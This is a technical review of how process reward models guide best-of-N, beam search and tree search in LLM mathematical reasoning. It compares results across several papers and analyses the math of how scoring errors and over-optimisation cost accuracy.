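Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study the shape of the curve. They assume that no two solutions have the same score and replace each score with its percentile $u$ among the policy's solutions. If $g(u)$ is the share of correct solutions at percentile $u$, the accuracy of best-of-N is

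$$A_N=\int_0^1 g(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

This curve can have both a trough and a peak, although their theorem states that for any bounded measure of true quality it either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one peak or trough. Suppose half the solutions in the bottom 70% of scores are correct, none between the 70th and 99th percentiles, all between the 99th and 99.99th, and none above that. Accuracy is then 36% at $N=1$, 11% at $N=8$, 94% at $N=500$ and 1% at $N=50{,}000$. The proof fails because it applies a theorem about sign changes to a function that varies with $N$, and that theorem holds only for a fixed function. The single peak does follow if the share of correct solutions rises with the score up to some percentile and falls after it. This pattern is plausible for a PRM that is reliable except at its highest scores, but a developer would have to check for it.

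Khalaf and colleagues propose three ways to limit the damage. HedgeTune uses a sample of solutions with known quality to find the $N$ at which the curve stops rising. Soft best-of-N draws one of the $N$ candidates at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the candidate's score and a smaller $\lambda$ gives the scores less influence. Best-of-Poisson makes $N$ itself random, which closely approximates the best possible trade-off between scoring highly on average and staying close to the policy. Their experiments used small Pythia models on summarisation and general instructions. In one, the scorer was wrong only about the top 5% of responses, yet a well-tuned soft best-of-N had about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-N from around 50 samples onwards.

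HedgeTune requires solutions of known quality. In mathematics, an answer key can establish that quality, so a developer could tune $N$ on practice problems. But the best $N$ for a new problem depends on how often the policy solves it and how the wrong solutions score, and the developer can't measure either without the answer.

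## Best-of-N, beam search and tree search compared

When a search acts on the PRM's scores for unfinished solutions, the damage from a wrong score depends on whether the search can reverse the decision.

### Which decisions a search can reverse

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested beam search with four prefixes and six sampled next steps from each. In every round, the PRM scores the 24 extended prefixes, and the search keeps the four highest-scoring ones and deletes the other 20.

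Once the surviving solutions are complete, the search uses their scores to choose which one to return. If the only prefix that leads to the right answer falls below the cutoff in any round, beam search deletes it permanently. One version ranks prefixes by their latest score. Another uses their cumulative score, so a single low score does less damage. If only one prefix survives each round, beam search becomes *greedy search*.

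*Greedy best-first search* keeps a list of all the prefixes it has not yet extended. It repeatedly takes the one with the highest score, samples eight next steps from it and adds the results to the list. A low score therefore postpones a prefix but does not delete it. For example, if the first two prefixes score 0.90 and 0.85, the search extends the first, and if all its continuations score below 0.85, it extends the second next. The search returns the first finished solution it reaches without comparing it with another, so the decision to stop is irreversible.

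*Monte Carlo tree search*, or MCTS, repeats four operations. It walks down the tree from the problem statement to a prefix worth extending, adds new steps there, obtains a score, and updates the averages of every prefix on the path back up. Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, give a common rule for the walk down. At each fork, the search takes the branch $s$ with the highest value of

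$$\frac{W_s}{m_s}+c\,P_s\sqrt{\frac{\ln m_p}{m_s}},$$

where $W_s$ is the sum of the scores in the branch, $m_s$ is the number of prefixes in it, $m_p$ is the same count for the parent, $P_s$ is a prior weight for the branch and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours branches with high scores, and the second favours branches that the search has seldom visited. Take $c=\sqrt2$, $P_s=0.5$ for both branches and $m_p=9$. A branch with six prefixes and an average score of 0.70 gets 1.13, while one with two prefixes and an average of 0.60 gets 1.34, so the search goes to the second branch despite its lower scores.

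Versions of MCTS differ in what the PRM scores. Cinquin and colleagues have the policy finish a solution from each new prefix and score only the finished solution. Miyamoto and colleagues score the new prefix itself, so the PRM's errors on partial solutions enter the averages directly.

| Procedure | What the scores decide | Can the search reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Which finished solution to return | No |
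| Beam search | Which prefixes survive each round | No |
| Beam search | Which finished solution to return | No |
| Best-first search | Which prefix to extend next | Yes |
| Best-first search | Which solution finishes first and ends the search | No |
| MCTS | Which branch to extend next | Yes, while the budget lasts |
| MCTS | Which finished solution to return | No |

### One model and one PRM on 23 problem sets

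Cinquin and colleagues compared these procedures using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the guided model and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the Qwen team's filtered PRM, as the scorer. They took problems from 23 sets that range from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics.

They define the value of a prefix as 1 if some continuation reaches the correct answer through valid steps, and 0 otherwise. The PRM is supposed to estimate the probability that this value is 1. The target is therefore viability with the added requirement that every step be valid. This is close to step correctness, because the value stays 0 after one invalid step. Prefix A, the slow enumeration, has a value of 1. Prefix B, which contains the repairable slip, has a value of 0 even though the model succeeds from it 70% of the time.

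The paper sets out three scenarios for how far a search can trust the PRM:

- The PRM ranks all possible next steps correctly. The search can then take the highest-scoring step every time and never needs to go back.
- The scores mean something only for finished solutions. The search should then collect finished solutions and return the one with the highest score, as best-of-N does.
- Scores for partial solutions help but are unreliable, too low for some good prefixes and too high for some bad ones. The paper leaves open what a search should maximise in this case.

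Even a PRM that ranks steps correctly leaves a practical problem, since a policy can write far more next steps than anyone can score. Cinquin and colleagues therefore propose a rule for when to stop sampling. If the best score so far is $m$ and each new sample has a cost $c$, another sample is worthwhile when the expected improvement exceeds the cost:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,f-m)\big]>c,$$

where $f$ is the score of the next sample. The value of $m$ at which the two sides are equal is called the Gittins index, and the search stops once its best score reaches it. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the left side would be $(1-m)^2/2$. A cost of 0.05 would then give a threshold of 0.68, which takes about three samples on average, and a cost of 0.005 would give 0.90 and about ten samples. The real distribution of scores is unknown and differs between prefixes, so the method fits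 one to the scores it has seen and updates it as more arrive. One version keeps the cost at 0.05. The other starts with a low cost and raises it as the sampling budget runs out, which allows more exploration early in the search.

The table gives the average accuracy over the 23 sets, the total number of tokens the policy generated, and how often the procedure reached a final answer.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens (millions) | Reached an answer |
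|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, last-step score | 72.7% | 82 | 98% |
| Majority vote among 8 | 71.4% | 82 | 98% |
| Greedy, 6 samples per step | 71.6% | 56 | 98% |
| Greedy, 20 samples per step | 71.2% | 187 | 98% |
| Adaptive sampling, fixed cost | 70.5% | 90 | 98% |
| Adaptive sampling, rising cost | 71.4% | 143 | 99% |
| Beam search, latest score | 71.8% | 202 | 99% |
| Beam search, cumulative score | 71.9% | 210 | 97% |
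| MCTS | 71.2% | 894 | 98% |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 652 | 53% |

None of the searches beat best-of-8. Beam search and MCTS were not significantly worse, but beam search used about 2.5 times as many tokens and MCTS used 11 times as many. With the tokens MCTS used, best-of-N could have drawn about 87 solutions per problem instead of eight. Greedy search with six samples was the only method that used fewer tokens than best-of-8. It performed slightly worse, and the difference was statistically significant.

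MCTS has a lower average than best-of-8 only because of MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which MCTS scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that set, MCTS averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages 72.6%. MCTS does well on most other sets, so its low score on this one may come from something like the answer format. MCTS also had the highest accuracy on six sets, more than any other method, and solved 15 of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, compared with nine for best-of-8.

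Best-first search mostly failed by not finishing. On GSM8K, where best-of-8 got 96.4%, it got 46.3%, and those problems are too easy for bad choices of steps to explain the difference. Each extension adds eight prefixes to the list, and whenever a shorter prefix has a slightly higher score than the longer ones, the search goes back to it. A version meant to favour deeper prefixes reached only 48.1%. (The formula printed for it multiplies the score by the maximum depth minus the current depth, which would favour shallow prefixes.)

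At least one of the eight sampled solutions had the right answer for 79.8% of problems, seven percentage points more than best-of-8 achieved. Cinquin and colleagues take this gap as evidence that the PRM estimates value poorly. The gap does show that the PRM misranks finished solutions, but it overstates how often, because several of the datasets are multiple-choice. Eight attempts at a multiple-choice question will often include the right letter by luck, and a right letter reached through invalid reasoning has a value of 0 under the paper's definition.

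### What the weak early correlations can show

Cinquin and colleagues also measured the correlation between the PRM's scores and whether the final answer was right. It was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was generally higher on GSM8K and MATH, which supplied the PRM's training problems, than on the other sets, but about 30 steps from the end it was low for both groups. For last-step scores, however, the correlation was higher on AIME 2024 (0.62) and SVAMP, another arithmetic set (0.70), than on GSM8K (0.56).

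The paper concludes that the PRM's reliability "degrades with reasoning depth". This wording is easy to misread, because the scores are least reliable at early steps, far from the end.

A perfect estimate of success probability would show the same pattern. Let $Y$ be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, let $p$ be the overall success rate, and let $q_t$ be the true success probability after step $t$. The covariance between $q_t$ and $Y$ equals the variance of $q_t$, so

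$$\operatorname{corr}(q_t,Y)=\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q_t)}{p(1-p)}}.$$

Under plain sampling, $q_t$ is the average of $q_{t+1}$ over the steps the policy might write next. It follows that

$$\operatorname{Var}(q_{t+1})=\operatorname{Var}(q_t)+\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(q_{t+1}\mid\text{prefix at }t)\big].$$

The last term can't be negative, so the variance never falls from one step to the next, and the correlation rises with it until it reaches 1 at the end. Suppose a policy solves a problem 60% of the time, and its first step leaves $q$ at 0.9 in half of its attempts and at 0.3 in the other half. A perfect PRM gives the problem statement the same score in every attempt, so that score can't predict which attempts will succeed. After the first step, the correlation is 0.61.

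The decline from 0.5 to 0.37 is therefore not evidence of PRM error by itself. With an overall success rate of 70%, 0.37 would be the best possible correlation at early steps if the true success probabilities there had a standard deviation of 0.17. They probably vary more than that across problems as different as school arithmetic and AIME, so the PRM probably does make errors at early steps, but we can't tell from the correlation how large they are. The correlation near the end is stronger evidence of error, because a perfect score would have a correlation close to 1 there and the PRM's is about 0.5.

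The two figures also come from different sets of solutions. The average sampled solution has 9.7 steps, so only longer-than-average solutions have a prefix ten steps before the end, and these tend to belong to harder problems. The variance argument follows a solution forward, so it applies only approximately to prefixes counted back from the end.

Measuring the early error would require sampling rollouts from each prefix and comparing the PRM's score with the fraction that succeed, as Qiao and colleagues did for PRMs that read images. This would test the PRM against success probability, but Cinquin and colleagues chose a different target, and checking it would also require judging whether the steps are valid.

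Other results in the paper better support its explanation that relying on partial-solution scores hurts tree search. Greedy search did not improve when the number of samples per step rose from six to 20, as it should have if the highest-scoring step were usually the best one. MCTS, which used only the scores of finished solutions, had the best average rank of the tree searches. But it also generated far more tokens than any of the others, so its rank can't be attributed to the scores alone.

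### Where beam search has done better

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* that beam search had an advantage in some conditions. They tested Google's PaLM 2-S* on the 500 MATH test problems. They first used a PRM trained on PRM800K, but even best-of-N easily exploited its errors, probably because GPT-4 had written the solutions in that dataset. They then trained a PRM on rollouts from PaLM 2-S*, so its scores estimated that model's chance of success.

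For a budget of $N$, their beam search scores $N$ prefixes in each round, keeps $N/M$ of them and samples $M$ next steps for each prefix kept. With $N=64$ and $M=4$, it keeps 16 prefixes per round. This takes about as much compute as sampling 64 complete solutions, so the comparison with best-of-64 is fair. Both methods choose the final answer by a vote weighted by PRM scores.

Beam search was clearly more accurate than best-of-N at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew towards 256, and it often became less accurate than best-of-N. Snell and colleagues then divided the problems into five difficulty levels, using the model's success rate over 2,048 attempts at each problem. On the two easiest levels, beam search lost accuracy as the budget increased, while best-of-N did not. Beam search was consistently better on the next two levels, and no method helped much on the hardest.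 Some beam search solutions ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long, both signs of over-optimisation.

The paper also tested *lookahead search*, in which the policy continues each prefix for up to three more steps and the PRM scores the result. This should make the scores more accurate, but it generally did worse than the other methods when the extra steps counted towards the budget. Choosing the best method for each level of difficulty came close to the accuracy of best-of-64 with 16 solutions, not counting the compute needed to estimate each problem's difficulty.

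*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for the effect of difficulty. When good steps are rare, the amount of sampling best-of-N needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps, while the amount needed by the paper's version of beam search grows only polynomially, provided the scorer's errors are small. Botta and colleagues' string of zeros is an extreme example of this advantage. The advantage shrinks when good steps are common. If a solution needs ten steps and each goes right 97% of the time, an ordinary attempt already succeeds 74% of the time, so pruning helps little.

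Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) made the most extensive later comparison in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*. They tested seven PRMs and budgets from 4 to 256 on MATH500 and AIME 2024, with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters. When the PRMs guided Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, best-of-N usually won with the Math-Shepherd PRM and with two PRMs from the RLHFlow project. The search methods won with the Qwen team's PRMs, including the 7-billion-parameter one that Cinquin and colleagues used.

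The same PRM may have led to different results because the guided models differed. In Liu and colleagues' tests, search beat best-of-N for small Qwen2.5 models and lost to it for large ones. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did best with best-of-N on easy problems and with beam search on harder ones, much as Snell and colleagues had found, but with 72-billion-parameter models best-of-N won at every difficulty level. Cinquin and colleagues' guided model is small but specialised in mathematics, and it solves 79.8% of MATH500 problems in one attempt, about as many as the general-purpose Qwen2.5-14B. It also had little room to improve on seven of the 23 problem sets, where best-of-8 already scored above 90%.

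Liu and colleagues attribute the failures with the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs to policy mismatch, because the training solutions came from models other than the one being guided. This fits the expectation that mismatch does more harm to partial solutions than to finished ones. But mismatch is only one possible cause, because these PRMs are also worse at finding errors on ProcessBench, and across the PRMs tested, those that detected errors better tended to give better results. The nominal budgets also didn't equalise computation. On the same budget, the guided model generated nearly twice as many tokens with one RLHFlow PRM as with the other.

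### When the measure is coverage

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) reached a conclusion about difficulty that looks like the opposite of Snell and colleagues'. They compared beam search with independent sampling by *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. Their guided models were fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B.

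With one finished solution on GSM8K, beam search with a PRM was more than 20 points ahead. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points on GSM8K and nearly 30 on MATH. The deficit tended to be larger on harder problems, whereas Snell and colleagues had found beam search most useful on fairly hard ones.

The disagreement is at least partly due to the choice of measure. Coverage favours varied solutions, and 32 independent attempts are more varied than 32 descendants of a few prefixes. But coverage measures success only if someone can recognise the right answer, while Snell and colleagues counted only the answer that each method chose. On easy problems, both methods also cover nearly everything, so their coverage can differ only slightly.

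The same experiments provide a rough test of the PRM's target. Yu and colleagues used both the PRM, trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels, and a verifier trained to predict the chance of a correct final answer. For each, the table shows the percentage-point change in coverage on MATH relative to independent sampling when it guided DeepSeekMath 7B.

| MATH level | Success predictor, 1 solution | PRM, 1 solution | Success predictor, 32 solutions | PRM, 32 solutions |
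|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | +8.5 | −3.1 | −11.6 |
| 3 | +21.3 | +12.1 | −15.6 | −42.5 |
| 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | +2.5 | −23.9 | −37.8 |

The success predictor did better at every level, including the two not shown. This supports using success probability as a target for search, but the comparison is confounded because the two verifiers also had different training data and guided differently fine-tuned versions of the model.

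A weak baseline can make beam search look better than it is. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) used the Math-Shepherd PRM to guide three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. Keeping four prefixes raised accuracy by 3.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 6.2 for Llama-3.1-8B and 8.9 for Mistral-7B. These gains are over a single sampled solution, so they don't show whether best-of-N would have gained as much. When the models' own confidence in their text replaced the PRM, Llama and Mistral lost 5.4 and 3.9 points and Qwen barely changed. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) also found that wider beams did not help or did harm across eight models, but it ranked prefixes by the model's own probabilities, so its results are not evidence about PRMs.

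### Tree search at equal cost

Miyamoto and colleagues tested every method at the same three budgets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 tokens per problem. The scorer was GenPRM-7B, which writes out its reasoning. In the next table, the guided model is Llama-3.1-8B and the figures are averages over the three budgets.

| Method | MATH500, hardest level | AIME 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 42.7% | 4.8% |
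| MCTS | 39.0% | 6.7% |
| Budget-guided MCTS | 43.4% | 8.7% |

Ordinary MCTS lost to best-of-N on MATH and did slightly better on AIME, by about one problem in 60. The budget-guided version, which Miyamoto and colleagues propose, multiplies the exploration term by the fraction of tokens left and adds a bonus for deeper prefixes as the budget runs down. It explores widely at first and later concentrates on finishing solutions, which addresses the kind of failure that ruined best-first search. It beat best-of-N by less than a point on MATH. The budget also counts only the guided model's tokens, not those GenPRM generates to score the many partial solutions in MCTS.

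The amount of compute tree search uses depends heavily on its settings. In *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026), MCTS generated fewer tokens than beam search and was slightly more accurate, whereas Cinquin and colleagues found that MCTS used more compute. The gap in tokens widened when the search could stop as soon as it found a solution with a high enough score. MCTS completes solutions one after another, so stopping early avoids the remaining exploration, whereas beam search has already generated all its parallel prefixes by the time the first one finishes. However, stopping early makes the result depend on a fixed score threshold, and therefore on how well the scores are calibrated.

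The clearest win for tree search is in programming. *ReST-RL* (Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang, 2025) trained a scorer to predict the expected reward from a partial program, where the reward is based mainly on the fraction of tests that the finished program passes. The training data came from searches with the same policy the scorer would later guide, a version of Qwen3-8B improved by reinforcement learning. On 500 programming problems, MCTS scored 64.2%. Best-of-260 with the same policy and scorer took about the same time, 41.5 seconds per problem, and scored 61.9%. This design rules out most other explanations for the difference, but 2.3 points on 500 problems is a small margin.

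*ReST-RL* also directly tests policy mismatch in tree search. Zhoubian and colleagues guided the improved policy with a scorer trained on the original Qwen3-8B, which solves far fewer of these problems. Accuracy was 63.0%, compared with 64.2% for the matched scorer, and the loss on four other benchmarks was also about one point. The outdated scorer therefore kept most of its usefulness, even though the policy had changed a great deal. Both policies started from the same model, so a scorer labelled by an unrelated model could do worse.

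### Delaying the first cut

When reasoning traces are long, a search can wait before acting on any score. Gambit, the method in *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), runs a fixed number of traces in parallel and uses a small network to score them from the guided model's internal state. At regular intervals, it deletes the traces with the lowest average scores and starts new branches from those with the highest. A trace can't branch until it reaches a minimum length, because early scores are noisy.

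On one hard AIME 2025 problem, Yang and colleagues paused 64 traces midway and sampled 64 continuations from the highest-scoring one. Of these continuations, 87.5% were correct, compared with 6.2% of independent solutions. Scoring can thus identify a much better prefix even on a problem the model usually fails, although Yang and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the method.

The improvements were smaller across full benchmarks. Compared with methods that delete weak traces without replacing them, Gambit gained up to 6.7 points on a 2024 Harvard–MIT competition and 3.3 points on AIME 2025, equivalent to one problem in 30. It also used up to 68.5% fewer tokens than ordinary parallel sampling.

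## How pruning turns scoring errors into lost solutions

Beam search deletes most of its candidates in every round and never restores them. Suppose one of 16 candidate prefixes is good and the PRM's errors are random. If just one of the 15 bad prefixes is scored too high, that can be enough to push the good one out. Beam search is exposed to this winner's curse in every round, while best-of-N is exposed only once per problem, when it picks a finished solution.

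### The risk in a single round

Joo and Klabjan turn this into a theorem about viable prefixes (those with at least one correct completion) and non-viable ones. They assume that a PRM's score is the prefix's true value plus a bias plus noise. The bias can vary between prefixes within a fixed limit. The noise is independent across candidates and normally distributed with standard deviation $s$. Neither the limit nor $s$ grows with solution length.

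Take a greedy search, and suppose a round has $V$ viable and $W$ non-viable candidates. Let $G$ be the largest advantage that any viable candidate has over any non-viable one once bias is included but before noise. The proof sets a cutoff $a$ standard deviations above the best noise-free score of a viable candidate. The search must fail if every viable candidate scores below the cutoff and at least one non-viable candidate scores above it. Each viable candidate stays below with probability at least $F(a)$, where $F$ is the standard normal distribution function, and each non-viable one gets above with probability at least $1-F(a+G/s)$. Because the noise is independent, the probabilities multiply:

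$$P(\text{failure})\;\ge\;\max_a\; F(a)^V\Big[1-F\big(a+G/s\big)^W\Big].$$

With $V=2$, $W=14$ and $G/s=1$, the best cutoff is near $a=0.43$. Both viable candidates score below it 44% of the time, and at least one of the 14 others scores above it 67% of the time. Multiplying these probabilities shows that the search fails at least 30% of the time.

This is only a lower bound, because the search can also fail in ways the cutoff argument leaves out. If both viable candidates have exactly the advantage $G$ over all the others, the true failure rate is 56%. A random choice would fail 87.5% of the time, so the PRM still helps a great deal. The failure rate also depends on how many viable candidates the policy produces. With eight viable and eight non-viable candidates, the same PRM would fail only 12% of the time.

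### How the risk builds up over a solution

If each round has a probability of at least $d$ of losing the last viable prefix, the search still has one after $T$ rounds with probability at most $(1-d)^T$. This bound is 17% after five rounds at $d=0.30$, and 36% after 20 rounds at $d=0.05$. A second theorem adds the chance that the policy generates no viable continuation. If one continuation in eight is viable, none of 16 samples is viable 12% of the time.

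The paper's abstract goes further than these results by describing non-viable prefixes as more likely to receive spuriously high scores as reasoning gets deeper. The theorems assume that noise does not increase with depth, and deeper reasoning instead creates more chances to fail.

The product also treats every loss as final. That suits a model that never revises its work, but almost every prefix is viable for a model that corrects itself. For such a model, it makes more sense to separate prefixes with a reasonable success probability from those with a very low one. A search that drops every prefix in the first group then still has a small chance of success.

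Accurate scores would not remove the problem entirely. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs a case in which beam search rejects the better branch even though every value is exact.

### What a wider beam changes

A beam that keeps $w$ prefixes loses all the viable ones only if at least $w$ non-viable candidates outscore them. Joo and Klabjan extend their bound to this case by replacing the chance of one lucky non-viable candidate with the chance of $w$ such candidates. For the same 16 candidates, keeping four prefixes instead of one lowers the bound from 0.30 to 0.07 and the exact failure rate from 56% to 16%.

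That protection depends on errors being independent, which is unrealistic for prefixes from the same parent. These prefixes differ only in their last step, so a PRM error caused by the shared text will affect all their scores. The next table compares independent errors with the extreme case in which all 14 non-viable candidates have the same error.

| Prefixes kept | Failure rate, independent errors | Failure rate, one shared error |
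|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% |
| 4 | 16% | 11% |
| 8 | 3% | 11% |

A shared error makes greedy search safer, because the non-viable group has one chance of being overscored instead of 14. But when the group is overscored, all its members rise together and fill the beam, however wide it is. Joo and Klabjan acknowledge that real errors may be correlated in this way. They leave this correlation out of their theorems and address it separately in their proposed method.

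### Why more candidates can help or hurt

Sampling more next steps makes it likelier that a viable one is present, but it also gives the non-viable ones more chances at a high score. Dalal and colleagues derive a limit on the useful number of candidates. They assume one correct candidate, whose true quality is higher than that of the others by $\Delta$, and independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $n-1$ wrong candidates then has an expected score of about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$ above the wrong candidates' average. This equals the correct candidate's advantage when

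$$\hat n = 1+\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The limit is about 3 candidates if $\Delta=\sigma$, 8 if $\Delta=2\sigma$ and 91 if $\Delta=3\sigma$, so a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much larger pool.

$\hat n$ is roughly the number of candidates at which the best wrong one starts to outscore the correct one on average. Dalal and colleagues interpret it as the point beyond which search should do worse than a single sample, but their model does not imply that. With $\Delta=\sigma$, 16 candidates is far beyond $\hat n$, yet the highest-scoring candidate is correct 26% of the time, compared with 6% for one picked at random.

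The assumption of a single correct candidate also matters, because a policy that writes more next steps will normally write more good ones too. Suppose each candidate is viable with probability 1/8 and viable candidates have a scoring advantage of one standard deviation. Greedy search then improves with every increase in the number of candidates (middle column below), because viable prefixes make up a larger share of candidates at higher scores. In the last column, 2% of candidates are non-viable prefixes that the PRM consistently overrates by four standard deviations.

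| Candidates | Viable prefix chosen, random noise only | Viable prefix chosen, 2% overrated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 25% | 23% |
| 16 | 40% | 30% |
| 64 | 55% | 18% |

Random noise slows the improvement, but only systematic overrating reverses it, much as rare deceptive solutions eventually ruin best-of-N. Experiments by Dalal and colleagues also suggest this. Ranking prefixes by the model's own confidence lowered accuracy for Llama and Mistral. Pure noise could not have done this, because at worst it would have made the choice random, which matches the accuracy of a single sample. The confidence scores must therefore have favoured some kinds of wrong reasoning. With the Math-Shepherd PRM, accuracy was highest at the widest beam tested, which kept four of 16 candidates, so these experiments did not find a turning point for PRMs.

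Gan and colleagues varied the pool size while holding the beam width at four prefixes per round. They sampled 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each prefix, with Qwen3-1.7B as the guided model. The PRM trained on pseudo-labels did much worse than their own, and its results varied more with the number of continuations, especially on Gaokao, a set of Chinese exam problems. With 12 continuations, their larger PRM beat a scorer trained only on final answers by 4.9% on both Gaokao and MATH500. The gain from a larger pool therefore depends on the PRM.

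### Where failed searches lost their valid prefixes

In *Scaling Flaws*, Yu and colleagues traced failed searches to the rounds in which they went wrong. Their beam search sampled 64 candidate prefixes per round and kept eight. They sampled rollouts from each prefix, four on GSM8K and 16 on MATH, and called the prefix valid if any rollout reached the right answer. They attributed the failure to *generation* if a round produced no valid prefixes, and to *selection* if it produced some but the search kept none of them.

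The table gives the share of failed searches that they attributed to selection. The scorer was a verifier trained to predict the final outcome.

| Problems | DeepSeekMath 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.6% | 83.5% |
| MATH | 80.0% | 77.1% |
| MATH level 4, left out of training | 84.3% | not tested |
| MATH level 5, left out of training | 81.2% | not tested |

These figures probably overstate how much the verifier is at fault. On MATH, 64 candidates with 16 rollouts each give 1,024 attempts per round. If every candidate had a success probability of only 0.001, at least one would still count as valid 64% of the time, though dropping it would lose almost nothing. The test can also miss good prefixes. With four rollouts, a prefix with $q=0.2$ looks invalid 41% of the time.

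A test of the first round avoids some of this difficulty by comparing pools of different sizes, up to 256 candidates. Yu and colleagues measured how often the verifier kept at least one valid prefix. With more candidates, more problems had a valid prefix to keep, but the rate at which the verifier kept one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. This happened with both the PRM and the outcome-trained verifier. Keeping more prefixes narrowed the gap to perfect selection, but a gap remained even when the search kept 16. In the full searches, selection failed most often in rounds where few candidates were valid.

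### When repeated sampling overtakes the search

These losses help explain why guided search fell behind independent sampling on coverage. With the outcome-trained verifier on MATH, independent sampling overtook guided search at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

The problem was worse when the difficulty level was unfamiliar. When the training data for DeepSeekMath 7B and its outcome-trained verifier left out level 5 of MATH, the search's lead on that level shrank from 7.0 points to 1.2 with one finished solution, and its deficit grew from 23.9 points to 32.8 with 32 finished solutions.

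The comparison is also generous to the search, because it counts finished solutions and ignores discarded steps. The search sampled eight continuations for every prefix it kept, so a search that finished one solution wrote roughly as much text as eight independent attempts. A follow-up by the same researchers makes it possible to compare the two at similar cost. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, report these coverage figures for Mistral 7B on GSM8K:

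| Finished solutions | Independent sampling | Ordinary guided search | Uncertainty-aware search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 75.4% | 67.8% |
| 8 | 84.7% | 84.0% | 87.5% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 85.8% | 90.5% |

Eight independent attempts included a correct solution for 84.7% of the problems, compared with 75.4% for a search that finished one solution. The search has the advantage of returning a single answer, whereas someone would have to pick the right one from the eight attempts.

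The uncertainty-aware search needs a scorer retrained with ten small components on top of one network. The components' scores differ more for prefixes unlike those in training. For each place in the beam, the search draws a random combination of the components and keeps the prefix that this combination scores highest, so it sometimes keeps a prefix whose score is uncertain. This recovered nearly all the coverage lost at 16 solutions, but it only matched independent sampling while still generating several times as much text. It also did worse than ordinary search when there was only one place to fill.

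### Choosing partly at random

Other fixes change how the search uses the scores but leave the scorer unchanged. The simplest one in *Scaling Flaws* samples candidates with probability proportional to $e^{v/\tau}$, where $v$ is the candidate's score and a higher temperature $\tau$ makes the choice more random. Using DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, Yu and colleagues found that this raised the rate at which rounds kept at least one valid prefix by 2.8 points at $\tau=0.1$, 5.4 at $\tau=1$ and 6.1 at $\tau=10$. On the level 4 problems left out of training, the improvement reached 11.8 points at $\tau=1$.

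At $\tau=10$, if scores lie between 0 and 1, the highest-scoring candidate is at most about 10% more likely to be drawn than the lowest-scoring one, so the search chooses eight of 64 candidates almost at random. If the verifier's errors were independent and valid prefixes scored higher on average, taking the top eight would keep a valid prefix more often than a random choice would. The opposite result suggests that the errors are shared or systematic, and that the top eight are often similar prefixes with the same fault.

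However, keeping one valid prefix is an easy test for random selection. It does not measure how well a search fills the other seven places, and the researchers did not report whether random selection solved more problems.

They also tried finishing each candidate once and scoring the finished solution with the same verifier. Alone, that score improved selection by 1.7 points on MATH and 6.0 points on the unfamiliar level 4 problems. These gains were smaller than those from random selection, and the method required 64 completions per round.

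### Maximin search: penalising similar prefixes

The method that Joo and Klabjan propose, maximin search, keeps the PRM and discourages the beam from filling up with near-copies. It chooses a set $S$ of $m$ prefixes to maximise

$$\sum_{i\in S} r_i \;-\; B\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S}K_{ij}}\,,$$

where $r_i$ is the PRM's score and $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of two prefixes, from 0 to 1, based on the PRM's internal state. The constant $B$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $B=0$ gives ordinary beam search.

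Suppose a search can keep two of three prefixes. Two are near-copies that score 0.80 and 0.79, and the third takes a different approach and scores 0.74. The near-copies have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the third prefix. With $B=0.2$, subtracting the similarity penalty from the summed scores gives $1.59-0.39=1.20$ for the near-copies and $1.54-0.30=1.24$ for the 0.80 prefix and the different approach, so the search keeps the more varied pair. With $B=0.1$, it would keep the near-copies by a narrow margin. If the search can keep only one prefix, the penalty is the same for every candidate and doesn't affect the choice.

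The square root comes from a model in which similar prefixes have similar errors. If $B$ limits the size and roughness of the error function, the second term equals the largest possible error in the PRM's total score for the set. Subtracting it gives the lowest true total consistent with the scores, and the search maximises this minimum. Joo and Klabjan also prove that if a beam contains only similar, non-viable prefixes, swapping one for a dissimilar viable prefix with a slightly lower score can improve the objective. Such an improvement rules out the failed beam as the best choice, but it does not guarantee that the best set contains a viable prefix.

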